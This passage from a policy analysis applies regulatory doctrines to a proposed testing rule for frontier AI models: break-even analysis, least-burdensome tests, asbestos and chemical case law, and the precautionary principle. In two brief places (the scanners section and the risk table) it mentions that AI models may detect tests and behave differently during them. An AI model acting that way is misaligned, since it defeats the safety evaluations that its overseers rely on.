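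The overhaul can't remove the duty of adequate protection, because the statute imposes it. But the order directs the NRC to consider the economic and security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety, and a 2024 statute requires it not to limit those benefits unnecessarily. These instructions are in tension with the 1987 decision, in which Mikva relied on a 1973 ruling by the NRC's predecessor that a nuclear plant "is no safer because it is needed". However, the NRC could reach a similar result without mentioning benefits, by finding that adequate protection doesn't require defences against very rare events. Judges usually defer to technical predictions of that kind.

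A frequency threshold would work badly for AI. Nuclear engineers can estimate how often a pipe breaks or a tornado hits a site. If an agency regulating AI could consider only events with well-supported frequency estimates, it would have to ignore almost every unprecedented catastrophe, including any that were fairly likely.

### Airport scanners

The Transportation Security Administration began using body scanners at airports before it had written a regulation about them. The D.C. Circuit ordered it to consult the public, and the agency issued its final rule, *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology*, in 2016. The court's order concerned procedure, and only Executive Order 12866 required the agency to show that the rule's benefits justified its costs.

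The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, criticised the TSA for estimating neither the scanners' benefits nor a break-even point. The TSA's analysis for the final rule did include a break-even point. According to GAO, Congress's audit agency, the TSA put the scanners' costs from 2008 to 2014 at about $1.44 billion. The TSA calculated that the scanners would have to prevent one attack every 5.25 to 23.5 years, depending on the size of the aircraft, for the direct losses avoided to equal the yearly cost. It left out indirect losses, such as the wider economic damage from a major attack, and including them would have made the scanners easier to justify.

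The rule went into effect and the scanners stayed. But the break-even figures are for attacks prevented, which depend on both how often terrorists try (*p*) and what share of attempts the scanners stop (*r*). If the scanners stop only one in four attacks that would otherwise succeed, preventing one every 23.5 years requires such an attack about every six years. Stewart and Mueller (2011) studied the same scanners and assumed they would reduce the risk by only 5 to 10 percent. They found that terrorists would have to mount more than one attack every two years, on average, from American airports for the scanners to be worth their cost.

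Terrorists also adapt. If scanners make it harder to carry a bomb onto an aircraft, an attacker may choose a train station instead, and the total number of attacks will not fall. Reactor parts don't adapt to safety measures, but people who deliberately misuse AI may do so, like terrorists, because a criminal who can't get help from a tested model may turn to an untested one. Even AI accidents may be less predictable than reactor accidents, since some models can detect a test and behave differently during it. An agency that defends the testing rule should therefore estimate *r* for the danger as a whole, including what people do with other models.

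RAND, a research organisation, suggested making break-even analysis more informative by comparing the break-even point with the output of a probabilistic model of terrorism risk. It did this for another Homeland Security rule, on the documents travellers need at land borders. Officials can then check the break-even figure against the model, but the model relies on judgements about attackers' intentions that are hard to verify. *The Benefit-Cost Analysis of Security Focused Regulations* notes that officials have used difficulties like these to explain why security rules largely escape ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

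### Chemical plants and the disasters that didn't happen

In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Congress responded in 1990 by telling the EPA to write "reasonable regulations" that prevent accidental releases "to the greatest extent practicable". This standard requires more than a comparison of costs and benefits, but it doesn't bar the EPA from considering cost. The resulting Risk Management Program requires operators of roughly 12,000 facilities to assess hazards, plan for emergencies and report their accident history.

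After an explosion at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, killed 15 people in 2013, the EPA decided to strengthen the programme. It estimated that its January 2017 rule would cost about $131 million a year. Accidents at regulated plants had caused about $275 million a year in measurable damage over a recent decade, so the rule would have had to prevent almost half of that damage to pay for itself. The EPA did not estimate what share the rule would prevent. It argued that the $275 million left out important harms, such as lost business and the cost of emergency services.

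The largest omission may have been disasters that had not happened yet. Suppose an accident that would kill 3,000 people has a 1-in-200 chance of happening each year. At $13 million per death, the expected loss is $195 million a year, which would add about 70 percent to the EPA's total. But a ten-year record would have a 95 percent chance of containing no such accident, and an analyst who relied on it would then count the loss as zero.

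Officials also disagreed about what the rule could prevent. Federal investigators concluded in 2016 that someone had started the West fire deliberately, and opponents of the rule argued that accident-prevention measures would not have stopped it. Ammonium nitrate, the fertiliser that exploded, was not on the EPA's list of regulated substances, and the 2017 rule did not add it.

With no measured effect to argue about, each administration has changed the rule. The Trump administration delayed it in June 2017, and the D.C. Circuit struck down the delay in August 2018, according to EPA's history of the rule. In 2019 the agency rescinded or weakened parts of the rule, most of which EPA says had never gone into effect. The Biden administration issued a stronger version in 2024. In February 2026, EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) proposed to cut that version back. The law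 firm Spencer Fane, in *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), says the proposal would rescind several of the most significant 2024 changes. In August, the firm expected a final rule later in the year.

An AI agency would find it even harder than the EPA does to measure a rule's effect, because only a handful of companies build frontier models. The EPA can count accidents across thousands of plants and compare plants that adopted a measure with those that didn't. But an AI agency could record how often its tests found a dangerous ability that the developer had missed, and how often the developer fixed it before release. Those records would not give the number of catastrophes prevented, but they would be better evidence about *r* than the EPA had in 2017.

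### MetLife and the likelihood of failure

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a panel of regulators chaired by the Treasury secretary. The council can place a large insurer or other non-bank company under Federal Reserve supervision if "material financial distress" at the company "could pose a threat" to the country's financial stability. In December 2014 it designated MetLife, the country's largest life insurer, for this supervision.

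The council assumed that MetLife was in distress and asked what would follow, without giving a probability of that distress. Macey (2015), a law professor who criticised this approach in testimony to Congress, said the council defended it by noting that the statute sets no standard of likelihood. The council also declined to consider what supervision would cost MetLife.

Judge Collyer overturned the designation in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016). The council's 2012 guidance had divided the relevant factors into two groups, one for how badly a company's failure would hurt the economy and one for how vulnerable the company was to failing. With MetLife, the council used both groups to assess only the damage its failure would cause, and did not acknowledge the change. Collyer also faulted the council for assuming that other firms would suffer serious losses without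 estimating their size.

On cost, Collyer relied on *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), in which the U.S. Supreme Court held that an agency told to regulate where "appropriate" must consider cost. The designation statute also used that word. Hughes Hubbard's *Risk Is in the Eye of the Beholder* explains that Collyer found it "impossible" to tell whether the designation did significantly more harm than good, because the council had refused to consider the harm.

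In its appeal, the Financial Stability Oversight Council's *Brief for Appellant* (2016) argued that the statute allows for the inherent uncertainty of financial crises, and that the 2012 guidance had never promised an assessment of likelihood. The D.C. Circuit never ruled on these arguments, because the council dropped the appeal in January 2018, under a new administration. Collyer's opinion is therefore a trial judge's ruling that no other court has to follow. She held the council to its own guidance on likelihood, but did not hold that every statute with the words "could pose a threat" requires a probability.

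In 2019 the council changed the guidance, committing itself to assess how likely a company was to fail and to designate the company only if the expected benefits justified the expected costs. It removed both commitments in November 2023.

The council had a reasonable argument for not estimating how likely an insurer was to fail. Regulators are bad at predicting which firm will fail, and saying publicly that an insurer is likely to fail could make its customers withdraw their money. But the council had more evidence for such an estimate than an AI agency would. Financial crises are rare, but economists have studied centuries of them. The prices of a company's bonds also reflect how likely investors think it is to default, while no market provides a comparable estimate for an AI catastrophe.

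An AI agency can still avoid the council's mistakes. If it has said in guidance that it will consider both the probability and the severity of a catastrophe, it must do so or explain why it has changed its approach. If its statute contains a word like "appropriate", it should also quantify the cost of delaying a model, even if it thinks the danger plainly outweighs that cost.

### Unquantified benefits and the temptation of break-even analysis

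Masur and Posner (2016), in *Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation Under Uncertainty*, ask how an agency can certify that a rule's benefits justify its costs when it has not put a value on the benefits. They think agencies should usually make their best estimate, even a rough one, and revise it as they learn more. An agency that refuses to give a number still judges how large the benefit is when it issues the rule, but outsiders can't examine that judgement.

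Their advice is risky for AI. A guess of 1 in 500 may come from one official's intuition, and after a few rounds of review people may treat it as a measurement. An official who wants the rule can also choose a number that supports it. Officials can still rely on intuition or favor the rule they want without giving a number, but a published guess at least lets a critic ask where it came from and a later official see that it was wrong.

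Critics say that break-even analysis lets an agency justify anything because it seems to avoid guessing how likely a disaster is. An official can choose a terrible enough scenario, calculate that even a tiny probability would justify the rule, and declare that the real probability is surely higher. The scanner rule is open to this criticism because the TSA calculated how many attacks the scanners had to prevent, but the calculation included no evidence that they would prevent that many.

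The filtered vents are a good counterexample. The break-even accident rate was about twelve times the staff's estimate, so the analysis counted against a measure that the staff wanted. This was possible because their estimate came from earlier plant studies and risk models, independent of the break-even calculation. An AI agency has no estimate as good as that, but it could publish a range for *p*, with reasons, before it calculates the break-even point. The rule fails if the whole range lies below that point.

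Agencies should also keep track of how often they use the same catastrophe to justify a rule. If they credit each of five rules with removing a fifth of the original danger, a sixth rule has nothing left to prevent. Reviewers who see one rule at a time could easily miss this. The nuclear staff partly avoided the problem by assuming that plants had already completed the other safety work ordered after Fukushima, and crediting the vents only with reducing the danger that remained.

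Under Masur and Posner's approach, the agency would have to publish more than a break-even figure for the testing rule. If it published a best guess of a 1 in 500 chance per year of a catastrophe that would kill 100,000 people, it would have to admit that, by its own estimate, the rule's costs exceed its benefits once a week's delay is counted.

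## Comparing a rule with less burdensome alternatives

A rule can prevent far more harm than it costs and still fail a least-burdensome test, because a less burdensome measure might have been enough. The best-known case on such a test concerned asbestos, which hardly anyone in government doubted was dangerous.

### The asbestos ban

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let EPA restrict a chemical already on the market if it presented an "unreasonable risk", but required EPA to protect people adequately "using the least burdensome requirements". EPA chose asbestos, a mineral fibre that causes lung cancer and other fatal diseases, as a test case. It began work in 1979, reviewed more than a hundred studies, and in July 1989 banned almost all asbestos products in three stages ending in 1996. EPA expected the ban to save 202 lives, or 148 if it discounted lives as it did costs. The ban would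 cost $450 million to $800 million, depending on the price of substitutes.

In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck down the ban. Judge Jerry Smith accepted that a company challenging a regulation normally has to show that it is invalid. But EPA still had to justify its finding of unreasonable risk, and he held that it carried a heavier burden for a ban than for a milder restriction. The Act listed seven kinds of requirement, starting with a ban, and Smith read the list as a ranking from most to least burdensome. (The ranking is doubtful. The last item could force a manufacturer to buy back its product, which would often cost more than the warning label in third place.)

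EPA had compared only two situations, one with no further regulation and one with no new asbestos products. It had considered five versions of the ban, but they differed only in their dates. It had rejected warning labels and stricter workplace controls without estimating how many lives they would save or what they would cost. EPA reasoned that no level of exposure was free of risk, so anything short of a ban would leave some danger. Smith replied that Congress had not asked for zero risk. EPA had to decide what level of risk was acceptable and then consider the costs and benefits of each option, "beginning with the least burdensome". It could impose a ban only after showing that the less burdensome options would not be enough.

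Smith also limited the reasons EPA could give for rejecting a lighter option. EPA had argued that workplace rules would fail partly because the government would enforce them poorly. Smith answered that an agency must assume reasonable enforcement, since the government should fix poor enforcement by improving it. EPA had also promised waivers for products that had no substitute. But a manufacturer would have had to persuade EPA to grant one, so Smith held that the waivers did not lighten EPA's own burden. Under a similar statute, an AI agency probably couldn't defend a broad ban on releases by offering exceptions to developers who prove their models safe.

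One part of the opinion favours regulators. Smith let EPA ban future uses of asbestos, including products nobody had invented, although EPA could not estimate the costs and benefits. He thought it was enough that the Act covered chemicals that "will present" an unreasonable risk. An AI statute with the same words might let an agency write rules for models that developers haven't built yet. The agency would have a harder case than EPA did, though, because a new model may differ a good deal from the last one, whereas EPA was dealing with the same substance in each new product.

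### Cost per life and late evidence

Taken as a whole, the ban would have cost roughly $2 million to $5 million per life saved. That average concealed large differences between products. Brakes and similar parts accounted for nearly three quarters of the deaths EPA expected to prevent, at a comparatively low cost per life. For other products, the Fifth Circuit drew these figures from EPA's own analysis:

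| Product | Lives saved over 13 years | Cost of the ban | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaskets | 32 | $207–263 million | $6–8 million |
| Paper products | 0.60 | $4–5 million | $7–8 million |
| Coatings | 3.33 | $46–181 million | $14–54 million |
| Pipe | 3 | $128–227 million | $43–76 million |
| Shingles | 0.32 | $23–34 million | $72–106 million |

Smith remarked that swallowed toothpicks would kill more than a dozen Americans over the same 13 years. The bans on pipe, shingles and roof coatings would cost about a quarter of a billion dollars and save less than half that many people.

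The comparison is less damning than it sounds, because EPA counted lives saved only up to the year 2000. It called any later lives saved "unquantified benefits" and relied on them to justify the high costs. A 20-year-old who started work at the time of the decision would have remained at risk for more than 30 years after EPA's analysis ended. Smith objected that EPA could have estimated many of these benefits but chose not to. He wrote that unquantified benefits can "tip the balance in close cases" but were never meant to be a "trump card" that justifies any cost. The nuclear commissioners later made much the same distinction between stronger vents and filters.

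EPA had also changed its evidence after the hearings closed. It estimated some workers' exposure from data on similar activities, which raised its estimate of the lives the gasket ban would save from about 7 to 32. Manufacturers had no chance to comment on the new estimates or question the witnesses behind them. EPA said they could have worked out its method from data it had already published, but Smith thought that was too much to expect when the estimates accounted for most of the ban's benefit. An AI agency could easily make the same mistake, because a rule can take years to write and the most persuasive test results may come from models released after the comment period. The agency would have to reopen the comment period before relying on those results.

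The last major defect was in EPA's treatment of substitutes. An engineering study that EPA had commissioned left open whether asbestos-free replacement brakes would be safe on cars designed for asbestos ones. One of its authors predicted that extra deaths from skidding would outweigh the health benefits. The most likely substitute for asbestos pipe was PVC, whose manufacture uses a chemical known to cause cancer. Smith expected EPA to answer credible evidence that a substitute might be as harmful as asbestos, but not to test every substitute. Similarly, if a developer showed that customers would switch to an untested foreign model if a release were delayed, an agency defending the testing rule would have to address that evidence.

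### Did the test make bans impossible?

The case is usually taken to show that the test was impossible to pass. EPA had spent ten years on the ban and compiled a 45,000-page record, and if that couldn't support a ban on asbestos, it was hard to see what EPA could ban. EPA never reissued the rule, and it did not try to ban another chemical under the same section until Congress changed the law in 2016. In 1994 its officials told Congress's auditors that they would probably have to analyse every use of a chemical separately, and that a chemical could have a hundred or more.

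In *Unreasonable Risk*, Rothschild (2023) uses EPA's archives to argue that this lesson is wrong. EPA staff objected on moral grounds to putting a price on lives, so they assigned no monetary value to the deaths they expected to prevent. They also left out many deaths they had the data to estimate, including those of city dwellers who breathed asbestos from construction sites and car brakes.

Rothschild redid the analysis for three dates, using the information EPA had at each date. In 1984 EPA expected to prevent 2,279 deaths among workers, and she puts the cost at $5.8 billion, discounted at 3 percent. Including other diseases and the general public raises the number of deaths prevented to about 4,400. EPA's guidelines valued a life at $400,000 to $7 million, and at the midpoint of $3.7 million the benefits come to nearly $7.5 billion after discounting. By 1986, new evidence on city air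 would have raised the benefits above $20 billion.

Rothschild's case is weakest for 1989, when EPA issued the rule that the court reviewed. By then OSHA had tightened its workplace limits and manufacturers had abandoned several asbestos products. Putting a dollar value on the 202 lives gives benefits of about $330 million, against costs of about $450 million. The rule would have had to prevent roughly a third more deaths to break even. Rothschild thinks EPA would have reached that number if it had included deaths among the general public, and she may well be right, but she gives no total for that year. Her earlier totals also assume that the ban would have prevented all the estimated deaths among city dwellers, although a ban on new products would have left old asbestos in buildings.

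More importantly, these figures show that a ban was worth its cost, but not that labels or workplace controls would have been inadequate. That gap concerned Smith most. Rothschild thinks he was right to fault EPA for analysing only bans. But she objects to his statement that the ban could not stand if "any other regulation" would achieve an acceptable level of risk, because an agency can never rule out every alternative. She thinks analysing three or four would normally be enough.

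Donald Elliott, EPA's general counsel at the time, later gave a similar account. He said the decision, taken literally, imposed "an impossible and impractical burden", but he thought the judges really wanted evidence that EPA had considered less drastic measures and had rational grounds for rejecting them. The opinion partly supports this reading. Smith praised EPA's work on brakes and suggested that he might have upheld a ban on asbestos brakes for new cars if EPA had properly considered the alternatives. But his broader wording made rules easier to challenge because, as the lawyer Granta Nakayama pointed out in 1992, a company could always propose a slightly narrower rule and argue that it would protect people nearly as well.

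EPA didn't try again, so nobody found out which reading the court would have applied. Rothschild attributes this to demoralised staff, political appointees who preferred voluntary agreements, and companies that were already giving up asbestos. The usual lesson therefore overstates what the law required. It is more accurate about the test's effect, since not knowing how strict a test is can discourage officials who might have passed it.

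### After the 2016 amendments

In 2016 Congress removed the words "least burdensome" from the section on existing chemicals. EPA now decides whether a chemical presents an unreasonable risk without considering "costs or other nonrisk factors". If the chemical does, EPA must restrict it "to the extent necessary" to end that risk. EPA must still consider the costs and benefits of its rule and of at least one main alternative, but it no longer has to prove that every less burdensome option would fail. Democrats gave up some of the states' power to regulate chemicals in return for the change in how EPA considers costs. Rothschild thinks that was a poor bargain, because she believes cost-benefit analysis had never been the obstacle.

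Under the new law, EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos still imported into the country, in March 2024 and gave some users years to comply. Manufacturers sued in the Fifth Circuit, arguing that EPA had gone beyond what was "necessary" (Inside EPA, *Seeing High TSCA Bar, Industry Renews Call For Asbestos Rule Vacatur*, 2025). Their briefs still invoked the 1991 decision (Gelman, *Asbestos Ban Under Fire*, 2025). ADAO (2026), an asbestos-disease group that had sued for a stricter rule, reported that a government lawyer told the judges it was unclear when EPA could ever ban a chemical if it couldn't ban asbestos.

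On 19 November 2026 the court dismissed every challenge without answering her, because none of the challengers had proved the kind of injury needed to sue. Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, calls the ban the first asbestos ban under the Act to survive an appeal. The ruling is a victory for EPA but a weak precedent, since the judges did not decide whether the ban satisfied the amended law.

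Two months earlier, in *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA*, the same court had ruled on the merits and struck down both EPA's 2024 rule on methylene chloride and the finding of risk behind it. Methylene chloride is a solvent used in paint strippers and other products. The rule banned 40 of the solvent's 53 uses and put strict limits on the other 13, including an eight-hour average of 2 ppm in workplace air, where OSHA allows 25.

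Jones (2026), in *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*, reports that the court required a separate finding for each use of the chemical, whereas EPA had made a single finding for the whole chemical. The judges also read "to the extent necessary" as a limit on how strict EPA could be, and objected to bans and near-zero limits where EPA had not shown that a particular use required them. On this account, deleting "least burdensome" did not free EPA from comparing its rule with lighter ones. Anyone drafting an AI statute should therefore be careful with the word "necessary", which could bring back much of the old test.

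EPA might have won on many of the individual uses. Its 2020 evaluation had found an unreasonable risk in 47 of the 53 (Bergeson, 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners' Petition for Review*). But it later assumed that workers wear no protective equipment, and the judges found too little evidence for that assumption. The Act also requires "substantial evidence", which is a stricter standard than courts apply to most regulations, according to *The East Fork Decision* (Bergeson, 2026). An AI agency under such a law could not assume without evidence that developers would take no precautions of their own.

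A requirement to judge each use separately would be especially hard to apply to AI, because people may use the same frontier model to write software, plan a holiday or design a molecule. An agency that had to find an unreasonable risk in each use could never get through them all. A statute that let the agency regulate a model based on its capabilities would work better.

The law on chemicals is still changing. Bloomberg Law's *Court Stays Perchloroethylene Case So EPA Can Revise Rule* (2025) reports that the Fifth Circuit paused a challenge to a rule on another solvent while EPA rewrote the rule. According to Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* (2026), EPA had proposed to abandon whole-chemical findings before the court ruled against them, and Congress was considering the Act's future.

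### Two other versions of the test

The Consumer Product Safety Act still contains a least-burdensome test. Before issuing a safety standard under the Act's general procedure, the Consumer Product Safety Commission must find that the benefits bear a reasonable relationship to the costs and that the standard is the least burdensome one that would adequately reduce the risk. To ban a product, it must also find that no feasible standard would protect the public.

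If an industry has adopted a voluntary standard for the same risk, the Commission has to show either that the standard would not reduce the risk enough or that companies are unlikely to comply substantially. A similar clause in an AI statute would make developers' promises a legal obstacle to regulation. An agency that wanted the testing rule would first have to explain why the controls in the White House Accord of September 2026 were inadequate, or why developers wouldn't follow them. "Substantial" compliance is also a poor measure for catastrophes. If nine in ten makers of space heaters follow a standard, it will prevent most of the fires it could, but if five of six frontier developers follow one, the sixth might still cause the catastrophe.

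Congress can waive such a test where it wants faster action. In 2008 it told the Commission to write standards for cribs, strollers and other durable infant products without making the usual findings, and to make them at least as strict as the voluntary standards. It could also waive the test for a short list of AI dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and keep it for everything else.

The D.C. Circuit read similar words much less strictly in *Safe Buildings Alliance v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1988). Congress had ordered EPA to describe how schools should deal with asbestos in their buildings, using the "least burdensome methods" that protect health. EPA listed several responses it considered sufficient and let each school choose among them with advice from an accredited inspector and planner. Former asbestos manufacturers sued, arguing that EPA had to name the single least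 burdensome response for each situation, and that it couldn't do so without first deciding what level of airborne asbestos was safe.

Judge Harry Edwards rejected both arguments. No single answer could suit more than 30,000 schools, and Congress knew that experts disagreed about safe levels when it told EPA to act within a year. EPA had to find responses sufficient to protect health, but did not have to prove that each was strictly necessary. One of the law's sponsors had said that doubt "should be resolved in favor of affording greater protection".

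The two asbestos decisions conflict less than their results suggest. In the schools case, Congress had already decided that EPA must act, and the regulation let the people who would pay for the work choose the method. In the 1991 case, EPA itself chose the harshest option. Edwards also gave EPA's reading of the law deference that courts no longer owe. Still, his decision suggests a workable design for AI. Congress could require protection against a named danger, and the agency could list several sufficient measures and let each developer use the one that costs it least. The agency would then need evidence that each listed measure works, but it would not need to show that every less burdensome measure would fail.

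### Ranking the options for AI

Congress gave EPA a list of options, but no statute ranks the ways to regulate frontier models. A reasonable order, from lightest to heaviest, would be:

| Measure | What a developer must do | Why it might not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments | Keep its own promises | It can drop them when a competitor gets ahead |
| Disclosure | Publish its safety plans and test results | Outsiders learn only about the dangers it looked for |
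| Incident reporting | Tell officials when something goes wrong | The first serious incident may be the catastrophe |
| Audits | Let outsiders check whether it follows its safety plan | It may follow a weak plan perfectly |
| Testing | Let outsiders test each model before release | A model may behave differently in a test than in use |
| Licensing | Wait for official approval before release | Officials may approve a dangerous model |

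The testing rule falls between the last two, because it allows delays without requiring approval for every model. Parts of this order are debatable. Reporting a few incidents a year may cost less than publishing detailed plans, and a developer might prefer a short test to an audit that exposes its trade secrets. If a statute contained a least-burdensome test but no list, judges would have to settle such disputes.

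Suppose the agency compares the testing rule, which costs $200 million a year and reduces the danger by 20 percent, with audits, which would cost $40 million a year and reduce it by 12 percent. For a catastrophe that kills 10,000 people, a loss of $130 billion, audits break even if the yearly chance of the catastrophe is about 1 in 390, compared with 1 in 130 for the testing rule.

The testing rule does worse when it is compared with audits. It costs $160 million more than audits and removes another 8 percentage points of the danger, which would be worth $10.4 billion a year if the catastrophe were certain. Dividing the extra cost by that benefit shows that testing is the better choice only if the chance of catastrophe is above 1 in 65. If the chance is 1 in 100, the testing rule still passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, with benefits $60 million a year above its costs, but audits are better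 because their benefits exceed their costs by $116 million. If testing also delayed releases by a week, at a cost of $2 billion a year, and audits caused no delay, the chance would have to be above about 1 in 5 to justify the extra spending.

Under a strict least-burdensome test, the agency must instead determine whether audits would reduce the danger to an acceptable level. Suppose the yearly chance of catastrophe is 2 percent, and that audits would lower it to 1.76 percent and the testing rule to 1.6 percent. On these figures, the tests are worth their extra cost. But if the agency had set the acceptable level at 1.8 percent, it could require only audits, because they would meet it. At 1.7 percent, it could require the tests. At 0.1 percent, neither measure would come close, and the agency would have to consider licensing or even a ban. A demanding safety target can thus turn the least-burdensome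 test into an argument for heavier regulation, so developers and safety groups would probably fight hardest over the target.

### Why the test is hard to meet, and what speaks for it

The 12 percent figure for audits is an assumption. EPA had much better evidence on asbestos, because studies had linked the amount of fibre people breathed to their risk of cancer. It could therefore have estimated how many lives a tighter workplace limit would save. No comparable relationship connects the strictness of an audit to the chance of an AI catastrophe. Developers also often adopt several safeguards at once, so researchers can't easily separate the effect of audits from that of tests.

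The comparison between two measures is even less certain than the estimate for either one. The step up from audits to the testing rule would break even at about 1 in 16 if audits removed 18 percent of the danger, but at 1 in 130 if they removed only 4 percent. An agency might be fairly confident that audits reduce the danger and that tests reduce it more, and still not know whether the difference justifies $160 million a year.

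The number of alternatives is also a problem. Six measures can be combined in 63 ways, before anyone varies the details. A developer could propose audits plus incident reporting, or tests only for models trained with twice as much computing power. If the agency had to rule out every proposal, it would never finish. Congress could avoid this by naming the alternatives the agency must analyse, or by requiring a comparison with the three or four most plausible ones, as Rothschild suggests for chemicals.

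The agency need not try each lighter measure and wait for it to fail, because even Smith required only that EPA analyse the options. It could also collect evidence on how a lighter measure compares with the rule. If developers already had audits, the agency could run trial tests on the same models and record what the auditors had missed. If the auditors had caught six of every ten dangerous abilities that the testers found, the agency would have some basis for saying that audits provide 60 percent of the benefit of tests, the ratio in the example. This evidence would be rough, because the missed abilities might be the most dangerous ones, but it would be better than an unsupported guess.

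The best argument for comparing alternatives is that it can expose a costly requirement in a worthwhile rule. Suppose a licensing system includes the same tests as the testing rule, costs $600 million a year and reduces the danger by 21 percent. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 40, the system's benefits are about $683 million a year, so it passes a cost-benefit test as a whole. But the tests alone provide $650 million of those benefits and cost $200 million. The licence adds only about $33 million in benefits and costs another $400 million. The asbestos ban had a similar flaw, since the lives saved by banning brakes made the average cost look reasonable even though the ban on shingles cost at least $72 million per life saved.

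An agency can compare a rule with less burdensome alternatives without having to prove that none of them could work. It could list each major requirement with its added cost and estimated effect on the danger, and explain why it kept the expensive ones. For the licence, it would then have to say what official approval adds once independent testers have examined the model, and whether a power to delay only the models that fail those tests would work nearly as well.

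## The precautionary principle and its limits

EPA lost its asbestos ban partly because it couldn't say how well milder measures would work, and an AI agency would know even less about its own alternatives. Under the tests described so far, that ignorance mostly puts the regulator at a disadvantage. The precautionary principle either reduces that disadvantage or shifts it to the developer, depending on which version a government adopts.

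### Weak and strong forms

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under Principle 15, where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", a "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. This is a weak form of the principle because it rules out only one reason for delay. A government can still decline to act because a measure would cost too much or wouldn't work.

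Strong forms of the precautionary principle forbid an activity until someone shows it is safe. Druzin and colleagues quote the World Charter for Nature, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1982: where possible adverse effects "are not fully understood, the activities should not proceed". Read literally, this rule would stop every frontier model, since no developer fully understands what its models can do.

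European Union law takes a position between the two, and its courts have worked out the details:

| Version | What triggers it | Who must prove what | What it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (Rio) | A threat of serious or irreversible damage | The government must point to a credible threat, but need not prove that harm will follow | Cost-effective measures |
| EU courts and Commission | A scientific assessment that finds a possible danger but can't settle how large it is | Officials must show that the assessment supports their concern, unless a statute requires premarket approval | Proportionate measures, including bans, which officials must review as evidence improves |
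| Strong (World Charter) | Effects that nobody fully understands | Whoever wants to go ahead must remove the doubt | A ban until they do |

### How European judges apply it

In December 1998 the Council of the European Union banned four antibiotics used in animal feed to speed up growth. Officials feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance to people, making related drugs useless in hospitals. Nobody had proved that this happened. The EU's own scientific committee on animal nutrition had reviewed one of the four, virginiamycin, and had not advised withdrawing it. Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, sued.

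In *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (2002), the EU's second-highest court upheld the ban on antibiotic additives. According to the court's press release, reprinted in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), officials can't act on "mere conjecture" or aim for "zero risk". Before they act, they need as thorough a scientific assessment as the urgency allows, and there has to be some probability of harm. But they don't have to wait until the danger is fully apparent.

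The judges also distinguished the scientists' job of assessing the risk from the officials' job of deciding how much risk society should accept (Segnana 2002, *The Precautionary Principle*). Officials may reject a committee's advice if they give reasons of a comparable scientific standard. Here the Council had drawn on material in the committee's own opinion and on a new Danish study in live rats, which the committee had dismissed in one sentence. The Council's case was also helped by the fact that resistance is nearly irreversible once it spreads. The judges let the Council protect related drugs that doctors might need later, even though Danish doctors weren't yet using them on patients.

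This standard is much easier for a regulator to meet than the one in the Benzene case, where OSHA had to show that a significant risk was more likely than not. The Council needed only enough scientific indications that a risk existed. In a companion case about another of the four antibiotics, bacitracin zinc, the scientific committee had given no opinion, and the judges let the Council reason from what was known about similar antibiotics. An AI agency would want to do the same, using tests on one frontier model as evidence about its successor, but it would have to explain why the two are alike.

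Two months later the same court, the Court of First Instance, ruled against a precautionary measure. In 2000 the European Commission, the EU's executive, had ordered member states to withdraw several anti-obesity drugs. *Artegodan v. Commission* (2002) annulled the orders, mainly because the Commission had no power to issue them. The court added that the orders would have been invalid even if the Commission had had that power, because it relied on the same studies in 2000 as when it approved continued sales in 1996. Only the medical consensus had changed, with doctors now expecting such drugs to work in the long term.

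The judgment, published by the legal database BAILII, describes precaution as a general principle of EU law that covers health and safety as well as the environment. It also explains that a company must prove a medicine is safe and effective before selling it. Once the medicine is on sale, the burden shifts to the authority, which needs only "solid and convincing evidence" that reasonably raises doubts. If new data cause serious doubts and the drug's risks now seem to outweigh its benefits, the authority must act. The judges denied that this reversed the burden of proof, and they were right in that an authority with no new evidence still loses, but in practice the rule greatly lowers the standard of proof.

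The EU's highest court upheld the result in 2003 solely on the question of power. The passages on precaution therefore did not decide the case, although later judgments have relied on them. Under the same approach, an AI agency that had cleared a model could recall it after a serious incident or a newly discovered way around its safeguards, but not because experts had become more worried about the same test results.

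### The EU's conditions and the AI Act

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) lists conditions for precautionary measures. A measure should be proportional to the level of protection officials have chosen, treat similar cases alike and be consistent with what they have done elsewhere. Officials should examine the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, though health takes priority over economic interests, and review the measure as science develops. The measure is provisional because it is subject to this review, but it doesn't need an expiry date and can last as long as the evidence stays inconclusive and the risk remains too high for society to accept.

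Proportionality resembles the least-burdensome test, because EU law requires officials to choose the least onerous suitable measure. But EU judges review that choice less closely. In complex fields they generally step in only if the choice was manifestly inappropriate, so the Council did not have to rule out every measure short of a ban. Under the Commission's guidance, a total ban is sometimes the only adequate response and sometimes excessive.

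Under EU law, consumers and the groups that represent them must usually show that a product on the market is dangerous, according to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*. Medicines, pesticides and food additives are exceptions. Officials can shift the burden of proof to a producer in a particular case, but not for all products.

The EU's AI Act, which took effect in stages from August 2024, follows this pattern for the most capable models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the testing rule's threshold. The developer must notify the Commission and has the burden of rebutting the presumption. For a model trained with less computation, the Commission has the burden of finding that it is about as capable. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them (including by attacking them as an adversary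 would), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

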